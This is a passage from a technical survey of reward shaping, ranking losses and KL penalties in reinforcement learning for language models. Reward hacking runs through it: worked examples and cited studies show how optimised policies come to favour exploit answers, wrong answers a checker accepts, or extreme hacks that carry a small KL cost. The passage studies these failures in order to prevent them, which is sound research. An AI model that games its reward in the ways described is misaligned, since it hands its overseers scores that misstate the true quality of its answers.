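- adding potential-based shaping with the task's own γ;
- multiplying every reward by the same positive number;
- moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's expected reward.

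The theorem assumes a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions, where every state is reachable. For a model that writes a single answer, it requires the shaped reward to be the base reward times a positive constant, plus a number that depends only on the prompt. Preserving the whole ranking of policies therefore results in conservative shaping again.

Moving reward between results is safe only while their probabilities stay the same. Suppose the original reward is 0 for one side of a fair coin and 8 for the other. Changing it to 4 for either side keeps the expected value at 4, so the gamble still beats a sure 3. If the chance of the side worth 8 falls to 10%, the original gamble is worth 0.8 and should lose to the sure 3, but the altered reward still values it at 4. A reward learned in a simulator can fail this way when the real environment behaves differently.

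Preserving only the optimal policies leaves much more freedom, because the reward can penalise suboptimal actions by any amount. But Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues point out that practical algorithms often fail to find an optimal policy, so how the reward ranks the other policies may matter too.

### Unhackable proxies

A developer might settle for an unhackable proxy, which may rank policies less finely than the true objective but never reverses the true order of any two. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the robot follows fixed plans, a proxy that gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a plan above one that cleans more rooms. Rewarding only the attic would make the proxy hackable, because it would rank cleaning the attic above cleaning the other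 two rooms.

If the robot may act at random, even the two-room proxy fails. A plan that cleans the attic with a probability of 60% and never cleans the kitchen averages 0.6 under both the proxy and the true reward. A plan that cleans the attic with a probability of 50% and always cleans the kitchen averages 0.5 under the proxy but 1.5 under the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse plan higher.

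A useful proxy is unhackable over all stochastic policies only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does. The same holds for any set of policies that contains an open region, which roughly means that the set includes a policy whose action probabilities can all shift slightly in any direction without leaving the set. Restricting attention to near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not help, because both sets contain open regions. For finite sets of policies, such as all deterministic policies in a finite environment, less trivial unhackable pairs of true and proxy rewards always exist.

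Under this strict definition, one reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never encounter either policy. Skalse and colleagues note that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. Still, the theorem means that no ranking loss can produce a reward that ranks policies differently from the true objective and is also safe under unlimited optimisation. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking in practice requires limiting the available policies or the optimisation.

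### Pairs drawn only from old policies

A ranking loss is computed only on the pairs in its training data, which usually come from an earlier version of the model being trained. Suppose a reward model correctly scores ordinary answers at about 1, but gives a score of 11 to one odd type of answer that is worth 0 and makes up 0.1% of the data. The average error is only about 0.01, and the reward model ranks about 99.8% of random pairs correctly. Training on this reward with a KL penalty and β = 1 multiplies the probability of the odd type, relative to the rest, by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The odd type then makes up 96% of the trained model's answers, and the average true worth of all its answers drops from about 1 to 0.04.

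*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that accuracy on held-out comparisons is not enough to guarantee good behaviour after optimisation. There is a guarantee if every possible answer makes up at least a share p of the data. If the average error is ε, the policy that is optimal for the learned reward then falls short of the best policy by at most ε/p. But any particular long text has a share close to zero, which makes the bound too large to be useful for language models.

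*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) instead weights the error on each answer by how often the optimised policy would produce it, which bounds how much worse that policy can be. In the example, the error on the odd type would then dominate the average.

Even the weighted average needs a sensible scale. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, note that two rewards can be arbitrarily close in ordinary distance and still rank policies in opposite orders. If answer A is worth 0.01 and answer B is worth 0, a reward that swaps these numbers has a tiny error but prefers the worse answer. They use a distance that first removes the effects of potential-based shaping and of moving reward between an action's possible results, then rescales both rewards to the same size. This distance is zero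 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically.

One remedy is to retrain the reward model as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reuses the old comparisons but gives more weight to answers the current policy favours. In the example, an odd answer would count about 960 times as much as before. Retraining after every few policy updates clearly improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. The method requires the original model's probability of writing each answer, and it cannot correct errors on answers the original model never wrote.

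Collecting new comparisons avoids that limit. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) adds a learned correction g to a flawed handwritten reward, so g acts as a shaping term trained on human labels. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward, compares its trajectories with those of a reference policy and refits g to all the preferences collected so far.

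The pairwise loss does not determine which trajectory's reward should change when a pair is misranked. Suppose an exploitative trajectory earns 10 and a mediocre reference trajectory earns 4, but people prefer the reference. Lowering the first reward or raising the second by more than 6 would correct the ranking, but raising the second would also reward the reference policy's mistakes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore add two penalties, which fade over the rounds. One keeps the correction g near zero on pairs that the original reward already ranked correctly. The other keeps g near zero on the preferred trajectory of each misranked pair, so that g mainly lowers the exploitative trajectory's reward.

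The experiments covered pandemic policy, insulin dosing, traffic control and a small tomato-watering game. After two corrections, the method clearly outperformed all the alternatives except in traffic control, where it matched the best of them. Removing the two penalties made results worse and less stable in every task. Several competing methods alternated between good and bad policies as they received more preferences, because a small change in the reward could greatly change the policy.

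Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free preferences of a particular kind, comparisons that cover every trajectory of both policies, and a reward that fits all the preferences. The experiments used three random seeds per task and preferences that a simulator generated from the true reward. In the insulin task, training longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse, so the correction had not removed every exploit.

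### Noisy labels

The usual pairwise loss can give annotators' mistakes great weight. If the shaped reward correctly scores one answer 10 points above another but the annotator mislabels the pair, the loss on that pair is about 10, compared with almost zero if the label were correct.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, replace it with a symmetric loss. If z is the lead of the preferred answer, a loss ℓ is symmetric when ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals a constant K. An example is the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z), which never exceeds 1. Suppose a fraction ε of labels is flipped at random. The average loss for a pair becomes

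(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK

As long as ε is below one half, the noise only scales down the loss and adds a constant, so the same reward still minimises the loss. Nishimori and colleagues extend this result to errors that favour the first or second answer, since randomly swapping the two answers makes such errors symmetric.

The losses were tested on pairs of handwritten digits, where the reward model had to give the larger digit the higher score. The table shows the model's accuracy on new pairs with correct labels.

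| Loss | No flipped labels | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (the usual pairwise loss) | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
| Sigmoid (symmetric) | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |
| Ramp (symmetric) | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |
| Unhinged (symmetric) | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |

Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model directly on preferences with these losses produced smaller gains. On the UltraFeedback dataset with 40% of labels flipped, GPT-4o-mini preferred the model's answer to a reference answer in 60.7% of cases with the sigmoid loss and 55.5% with the logistic loss.

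Nishimori and colleagues also prove that if a reward orders all answers as the true reward does, the policy that maximizes it under a KL penalty has a higher true reward than the reference policy. This does not conflict with the coin-toss example, because the theorem guarantees only that the trained policy improves on its starting point, not how close it comes to the best policy.

The guarantee assumes unlimited data, comparisons of all possible pairs, and errors that do not depend on the content of the answers. The last assumption fails if annotators favor flattering answers. If most of them do, a reward trained with a symmetric loss will also rank those answers higher.

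A bounded loss also corrects severe reversals slowly. When the better answer scores 3 below the worse one, the slope is 0.95 for the logistic loss but only 0.05 for the sigmoid loss. The smaller slope is useful if the label is probably wrong. If the ordering comes from a reliable checker, such pairs are the shaping term's most serious errors, and the logistic loss is the better choice.

### Correct order with uninformative gaps

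A reward that ranks answers correctly can still provide a weak training signal if the scores are too close together. Suppose the answers a model usually gives score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, in the correct order. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the ratio of the best answer's probability to the worst's by only about 1.2. With scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, the factor would be about 22,000.

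*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this separation by the reward variance, the variance of the scores over answers sampled from the current policy. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of this variance, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum time ten times longer. A second theorem shows that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower at raising the true reward than one that ranks almost every pair of answers incorrectly but gives a very high score to one good answer. Both proofs assume exact gradients and very small updates, and the second also assumes that the probability of each complete answer can be adjusted separately.

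To test this on real models, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of dataset answers and answers from the policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They built a sixth by compressing the gaps between the true reward's scores without changing their order. They put all scores on a common scale.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on dataset answers |
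|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on dataset answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate models. During the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the learned models worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for reward variance, −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 for accuracy on dataset answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, one of them built to be accurate and slow,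 so the negative correlations may not hold in general.

Accuracy mattered more as training went on. With the learned models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall because of reward hacking. Models that were accurate on dataset answers but less accurate on the policy's own answers trained the policy poorly and tended to cause hacking, which is further evidence against relying on old pairs. In a separate test of four public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's own score the most, but the model was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much. The best reward model also differed between policies, so a developer has to measure variance and accuracy on answers from the policy that will be trained.

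### Ranked mean squared error

A recent alternative to the pairwise loss learns from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, take one trajectory from each rating class, rank them by their learned returns and compare the ranks with the ratings:

loss = average of (predicted rank − rating)²

If three trajectories have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but predicted ranks of 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. Ordinary ranks jump when two returns cross, which leaves no usable gradient for training, so the method uses a smooth approximation of the ranks.

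Kharyal and colleagues compare the new loss with an older rating-based loss, which pulls all returns in a class towards the middle of a preset range and so can exclude the rater's true reward. They prove that the new loss is lowest for exactly those rewards that rank every trajectory above all trajectories from lower classes. The proof assumes error-free ratings, a network able to represent the rater's reward, and sufficiently accurate approximate ranks.

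With simulated ratings on six control tasks, the method learned significantly faster than all four competing methods in three tasks and reached higher final returns in four. Its rewards also generally ranked trajectories more like the true reward did, as measured by the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. In a study with eight people, who each gave 100 ratings for one or both of two tasks, the method outperformed the older loss in both tasks (p < 0.006). The participants used 4 to 12 rating classes and often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar true returns, so the method worked with ratings far from the error-free ones in the proof.

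The ideal loss depends only on ranks, so it is the same for returns of 0, 5 and 8 as for returns of 0, 1 and 10. In tasks with chance outcomes, a reward that fits every rating perfectly can therefore wrongly rank an even gamble between 0 and 8 above a sure 5.

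## Setting a KL penalty against a reference policy

A learned reward can rank its training pairs correctly and still overrate an answer that rarely appears in them. A KL penalty does not correct that error, but a rare answer then needs a large reward to become common. The size of that reward depends on the KL coefficient β, the reference policy, and how the code estimates the penalty. Some widely used code applies a penalty that differs from the textbook formula.

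### The penalised objective and its optimum

For a given prompt, the KL divergence of the policy π from the reference policy π_ref is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. For each answer, the logarithm measures how many times likelier the policy is to write it than the reference is, and the divergence averages this over the answers the policy writes. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. A policy that always gives an answer with a reference probability of 0.30 has a divergence of log(1/0.30), or 1.2. If the answer's reference probability is 0.001, the divergence is 6.9.

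The penalised objective is the expected reward minus β times this divergence:

J(π) = E[R(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

To find the best policy, consider one that multiplies each reference probability by e^(R/β):

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(R(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting this in place of R in the objective leaves

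J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses this proof. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula by setting derivatives to zero. At the optimum, R(y) − β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) is the same for every answer, so any difference in reward between two answers is exactly offset by the difference in their penalties.

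Conservative shaping adds the same amount to every answer to a prompt. That amount cancels against Z in the formula, so the whole optimal policy stays the same. Any other shaping term multiplies the odds of answer A against answer B by e^(α(Φ(A) − Φ(B))/β). In the earlier example, the flattering answer led by 1.2 in Φ, with α = 0.3, so shaping multiplies its odds by 1.4 at β = 1 and by 37 at β = 0.1. To interpret a value of β, the developer also needs to know α and the scale of the rewards.

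### The Bayesian reading

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence. The reference policy is the prior, e^(R/β) is the evidence from the reward, and π\* is the posterior. A one-point lead in reward counts as evidence of about 7 to 1 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.1. A strong penalty (a large β) therefore produces only a modest update from the reference policy, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes.

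The Bayesian reading gives a reason for the KL penalty that is unrelated to reward hacking. Without the penalty, the optimal policy gives only the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward is perfect and many other answers are nearly as good. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They also distinguish two kinds of failure. The reward may define a bad posterior, or training may fail to reach a good one, and better optimisation helps only with the second.

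Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β. It also does not explain why, in some experiments, expected reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

### A worked example

Suppose the reference policy gives a good answer with probability 0.30, an ordinary one with probability 0.699 and an exploit with probability 0.001. The reward model scores them 1, 0 and 2. The table shows the optimal policy for several values of β.

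| β | Good answer | Ordinary answer | Exploit | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 30.0% | 69.9% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 1 | 53.6% | 45.9% | 0.5% | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 74.6% | 23.5% | 1.8% | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 66.2% | 1.0% | 32.8% | 2.38 |
| 0.1 | 1.3% | under 0.1% | 98.7% | 6.76 |

If only the good answer has real value, the true reward is that answer's share of responses. As β decreases, this share peaks at 85% when β is about 0.31 and then collapses, while the training reward keeps rising. Under the reference policy, the odds of the exploit relative to the good answer are 1 to 300. The exploit's training reward is one point higher, which multiplies those odds by e^(1/β), so the exploit becomes more common than the good answer once β falls below 1/log 300, or about 0.18.

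Now suppose a cap limits rewards to 1, so the good answer and the exploit score the same. Both probabilities grow by the same factor, so the good answer stays 300 times as likely as the exploit for every β, and the exploit's probability never exceeds about 0.33%.

In general, the odds between two answers at the optimum are

π\*(A)/π\*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × e^((R(A) − R(B))/β)

If two answers have equal rewards, the last factor is 1 and the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's odds between them. If the reference policy gives an exploit as often as an equally rewarded good answer, so does the optimal policy. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, apply this to a checker that accepts some wrong answers. At the optimum, the fraction of accepted answers to each prompt that are wrong is the same as in the reference model.

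Actual training may end elsewhere, because all prompts share one set of weights. Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on 64 multiplication problems, with a checker that also accepted one wrong answer per problem. At the start, about 13% of the probability on accepted answers was on the wrong ones. When the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, training cut this share to 2.5%, because penalizing an answer on the problems where it was rejected also made it less likely on the one where it was accepted. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems, the share ended at 16%, a rise within the margin of error. With a learning rate three times as high, it rose by 60 percentage points.

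### Fixed or adaptive β

A fixed β gives training a fixed target, π\*, but the developer cannot tell in advance how far that target lies from the reference. An adaptive β aims for a chosen KL divergence instead. One common rule computes the relative error

e = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL

limits it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1e after each update. If the target is 10 and the measured divergence is 12, β rises by 2%.

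An adaptive β protects better than a fixed one against an unexpectedly large error in the reward. If the exploit in the example scored 10 instead of 2, nearly 100% of the answers would use it under a fixed β of 0.5. A controller that held the divergence at 0.48 would raise β to about 2, and 12% of the answers would use the exploit.

The disadvantage appears when the reward carries little information. If the three scores were 0.01, 0 and 0.02, the same controller would lower β from 0.5 to 0.005 and produce the same policy as before, even if the differences were only noise. A lower limit on β prevents this. GRPO normally uses a fixed β, and *expo* (2026) proposes adapting it.

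### Choosing and moving the reference

The reference policy is usually the model at the start of reinforcement learning, often after supervised fine-tuning on example responses. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) gives the main argument for this choice. Developers typically train the reward model on this model's answers, so staying close to it limits how far the policy's answers move from the reward model's training data. However, the penalty also limits how much the policy can learn.

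The reference can also be the version of the policy that produced the latest batch of answers. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this reference for models trained from scratch, which have no earlier model worth staying close to. A penalty with β = 0.04 kept GRPO stable, but without it, errors increased during training on a sparse final reward. This reference limits the size of each update but not the total distance the policy moves.

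Developers can also keep a fixed reference for a while and then replace it with the current policy. If training reaches the optimum before each reset, the policy after k rounds is proportional to

π_ref(y) e^(kR(y)/β)

so k rounds at β are equivalent to one round at β/k. In the example, one round at β = 0.5 leaves the exploit at 2%, but five rounds bring it to 99%. Equally rewarded answers still keep their original odds. Resets are safer if the developer also collects new comparisons from each new reference and retrains the reward model on them.

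Resetting the reference policy lets the trained policy keep improving. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, note that regular resets can close the performance gap between training with and without a penalty. Ackermann and colleagues found that resets can also help preserve the reward model's accuracy, through their effect on the gradients. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) replaces sudden resets with an exponential moving average that follows the policy with a delay. This restrains fast changes more than slow ones, so if the policy drifts steadily towards an exploit, the reference eventually follows.

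### Estimating the penalty from samples

Computing the exact divergence would require a sum over every possible text, so training code estimates it from the sampled tokens. If a token has probability π under the policy and π_ref under the reference, the three common estimators are

K1 = log(π / π_ref)

K2 = ½ (log(π / π_ref))²

K3 = π_ref/π − 1 − log(π_ref/π)

K1 is correct on average but noisy, and it is negative whenever the policy gives the token a lower probability than the reference does. K3 is also correct on average, is never negative, and usually varies less. K2 is slightly off on average.

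The code can use a KL estimate in either the reward or the loss. In the reward, it subtracts β times the estimate without differentiating it. In the loss, it differentiates the estimate directly. Changing the policy alters both the estimate for each token and how often each token occurs. The loss version captures only the first effect and the reward version only the second, so an estimator with the correct average can still move the policy in the wrong direction.

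To see the size of the problem, suppose an answer is one token long, the reference gives A and B equal probability, and the policy has moved to 90% A and 10% B. The true divergence is 0.37, and it rises at a rate of 2.20 as the probability of A increases, so penalizing it pushes the policy back towards the reference. The table shows the average rate that each version produces.

| Estimator | Average value | Rate when used in the reward | Rate when used in the loss |
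|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.37 | 2.20 | 0 |
| K2 | 0.28 | −1.12 | 2.20 |
| K3 | 0.37 | −2.25 | 4.44 |

Putting K1 in the loss has no effect on average and only adds noise. Putting K3 in the reward pushes the policy further from the reference. Because K3 is never negative, the penalty is 2.39 for writing B, whose probability has already fallen too low, and only 0.14 for writing A, so the policy learns to write B even less.

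K3 in the loss is the standard choice in GRPO. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that for a single choice it minimises the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π). The optimum is then

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − R(y))

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reversed divergence mainly punishes a policy for abandoning answers that the reference often gives, and it does little to stop a rare answer from becoming common. Applied to the three-answer example, the formula gives the exploit 68% at β = 0.5, instead of 2%, and 87% at β = 0.2, instead of 33%. Equally rewarded answers still keep their reference odds, so a cap on the reward works as before. For longer texts, K3 in the loss does not correspond exactly to any divergence between whole answers, so these shares are only a guide.

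K2 in the loss is correct for a single token, but Tang and Munos point out that in a longer text it ignores how each token affects the divergence of later tokens. K1 in the reward includes this effect if each token's update counts the penalties from that token onwards.

Shah and colleagues tested K1 and K3 in the reward and in the loss by training two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on competition mathematics with β between 0.05 and 1. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β, and K1 in the loss made several runs unstable. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were both stable, but K1 in the reward gave better final results. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage was 6% on mathematics and 19% on university science questions for the Qwen model, and 16% and 4% for the Llama model. The reward came from an exact answer check, so the experiments compare how well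 the versions learn but don't test how well they prevent reward hacking.

When K1 is in the reward, the total penalty tends to grow with the length of the answer, which discourages long reasoning. If the log ratio averages 0.01 per token, the penalty is 5β for a 500-token answer and 50β for a 5,000-token answer. According to *ARMOR* (2026), developers of reasoning models often put the penalty in the loss to avoid this pressure on length.

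With GRPO, however, a KL penalty in the loss has uneven strength because GRPO divides the rewards, but not the penalty, by the rewards' standard deviation. For the earlier pair of correct answers with rewards of 1.01 and 1.03, this division makes the reward difference 100 times as large, so a β of 0.04 acts like 0.0004. The penalty is therefore weakest when only the shaping term separates the answers.

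Further errors arise when an older version of the policy generated the samples. Shah and colleagues note that none of their four versions is then exactly correct, though K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss still stabilised runs that were unstable without a penalty. DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) multiplies K3 by the token's current probability divided by its probability when sampled. Differentiating this ratio supplies the missing effect for each token. In the one-token example, this adds −2.25 to 4.44, giving the correct rate of about 2.20. DeepSeek reports that the uncorrected version could give very large weights to tokens whose probability had fallen far below the reference's, which destabilised training.

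*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of K3 with the gradient of K2. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces noise by averaging over all possible next tokens at each position instead of using only the sampled one. *LongZero* (October 2026) still uses the uncorrected form, with K3 in the loss, because it follows the GRPO code of verl, a popular training library.

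### Current practice

Many developers of open models now train without the penalty, especially when a program can check the answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls this common practice and reports that removing the penalty allowed larger policy changes without causing over-optimisation or instability. *GLM-5* (2026) drops it from reasoning training to speed up improvement. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omits it because the policy and a reference model did not both fit in the memory of two GPUs.

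The evidence is more mixed for training on human preferences. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* report (2025) recommends adding a KL term when such training collapses early. Its successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), removes the term, even when a generative reward model supplies the score. It makes only one update per batch of newly generated answers and reports that this helps stability.

Some developers use shaping terms without a KL penalty. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes five training runs with no KL term, three of which had shaping terms, such as a penalty for overlong answers. These runs trained only a small LoRA adapter, which limits the changes training can make but does not specifically discourage answers that were rare in the original model.

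DeepSeek has kept the penalty but varies its strength. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics, while other domains benefit from different strengths. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), KL divergence becomes the objective itself. DeepSeek first trains specialist models with reinforcement learning and then trains a single model on its own outputs to minimise

w₁ KL(π ‖ π₁) + w₂ KL(π ‖ π₂) + …

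where π₁, π₂ and so on are more than ten specialists and the weights reflect their importance. DeepSeek computes each divergence over the full vocabulary, because estimates from single tokens were noisy and often made training unstable. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) keeps the same general sequence of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation. GLM-5's training also ends with distillation, from its own earlier checkpoints, to recover skills lost along the way. The distillation stage has no separate reward to exploit, but if a specialist has learned an exploit, the final model learns to copy it.

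The case for dropping the KL penalty is strongest when the reward is pass or fail. An exploit that passes then earns the same reward as a correct answer, so the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's odds between the two, however small β is. Learned scores don't give this protection, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that training without the penalty risks reward hacking when the reward comes from a reward model or a language-model judge. Adding a learned shaping term to a pass-or-fail reward brings back this risk because passing answers no longer all earn the same reward.

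## Where the KL penalty does not stop exploitation

A KL penalty depends on how far the policy's probabilities move from the reference policy's, regardless of how good the new answers are. A policy can exploit a reward with little penalty if a few answers earn enormous scores, if a few actions determine everything that follows, or if the reference policy is unsure what a trusted person would do. Experimental results also differ on how much the penalty helps when exploits are less extreme.

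### Rare answers with enormous rewards

The reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the reward's error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a threshold t falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−at) for a > 0, and *light-tailed* otherwise. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if U is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy can reach any average reward, however high, with a KL divergence from that policy below any positive limit, however small.

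The proof constructs such a policy. It picks a high threshold t and raises the combined probability of all answers scoring above t to c/t. These answers each score more than t, so they add at least about c to the average reward. For large t, the KL divergence is at most

(c/t) × log(1 / P(U > t))

where P(U > t) is the probability of scoring above t under the reference policy. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the whole expression shrinks to zero as t rises. The table shows the cost of adding at least 10 points of reward when P(U > t) is t⁻³, which is heavy-tailed, and when it is e⁻ᵗ, which is light-tailed.

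| Threshold t | New share of answers above t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the true value V is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference can hardly change the average of V. The reward can therefore grow without limit while the answers get no better. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

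Lowering the shaping weight α does not help, because a heavy-tailed shaping term is still heavy-tailed after being multiplied by 0.01. Capping the term helps because a bounded reward has no heavy tail, but Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can distort a reward whose extremes matter. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to account for huge gains and losses.

The theorem shows that bad policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, reward and divergence are more likely to grow together, perhaps along with true value. They are more pessimistic about holding the divergence at a target, as an adaptive β does. In their informal model, a policy can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it hacks and how extreme its hacks are. Once the reward from hacking is large, the policy gains most by making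 its hacks more extreme, and it can offset the added divergence by giving up quality.

### Light-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if V and X are light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, then lowering β raises the average true value without limit. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability by e^((V+X)/β), which equals e^(V/β) × e^(X/β). Because V and X are independent, the second factor leaves the distribution of V unchanged. For instance, if V follows a standard normal distribution, its average under the optimal policy is 1/β, however large the errors are.

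This argument holds only if the error's tails fall faster than every exponential, as a normal distribution's do. An error with the tail e⁻ˣ also counts as light-tailed, but if β is 1 or less, a policy can raise the penalised objective without limit by increasing the error alone.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is standard normal and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, but is zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of quality. Even so, the highest scores go to ordinary answers with large errors. As the score threshold rises, the average true value of the answers above it approaches 1 instead of growing forever. (The paper gives the limit as 0, which makes the same point.)

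To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models from 2024 or earlier, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts from a Llama 2 chat model with the larger one. The scores looked roughly normal, except that the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences. The best scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's texts, but the chat model would almost never write it. Using it in 1% of answers would add 13.35 to the KL divergence and only about 0.02 to the average reward.

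These results suggest light tails, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. The results also come from two old reward models, so they are weak evidence about current ones, or about a learned shaping term that adds up scores over many steps.

### Penalising the states a policy visits

A different divergence can detect the changes that KL misses. The chi-squared divergence averages the squared relative change in probability over the reference policy's outcomes:

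χ² = Σ π_ref(y) (π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)²

In the heavy-tailed example, χ² grows from about 10,000 at t = 100 to about 100 million at t = 1,000,000, while the KL divergence goes to zero.

Laidlaw and colleagues apply this divergence to the states a policy visits instead of the actions it chooses. For example, a 1,000-step task might begin next to a switch that moves the agent to another room for the rest of the episode. The reference policy presses the switch 1% of the time. A policy that always presses it has a KL divergence from the reference policy of log 100, or 4.6, on the first step and zero afterwards. This averages 0.0046 per step over the episode, although the agent now spends all its time in a room that the reference policy seldom visits. The two policies' distributions of visited rooms have a KL divergence of 4.6 and a chi-squared divergence of 99.

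A bound on true reward explains the choice of chi-squared. Rescale the proxy reward and the true reward to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, and let r > 0 be their correlation there. Then

proxy = r × true + √(1 − r²) × error

where the error also has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new policy can raise the average error by at most √χ². Rearranging gives

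true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r

With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. With χ² = 4, the same proxy gain does not guarantee any true gain. The bound also suggests a penalty weight of √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, so a less trustworthy proxy needs a stronger penalty.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared KL and chi-squared penalties on actions, states and state–action pairs in five environments: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control, a tomato-watering game and language model training. They ran each setting with five random seeds. Without a penalty, the policies hacked the reward in all five environments. In the glucose and pandemic tasks, neither the KL nor the chi-squared penalty on actions produced a policy with more true reward than the base policy.

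State penalties are harder to implement because the probability of visiting a state can't be read directly from the policy. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish states visited by the new policy from those visited by the base policy, and estimate the divergence from its output. For a model that only writes text, penalizing divergence over states instead of actions changes little, since the sum of the expected token-level KL divergences already equals the divergence between whole texts. The choice between KL and chi-squared still matters for such a model. The switch example applies more directly to agents that use tools, because one command can change everything they encounter later.

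### An uncertain reference policy

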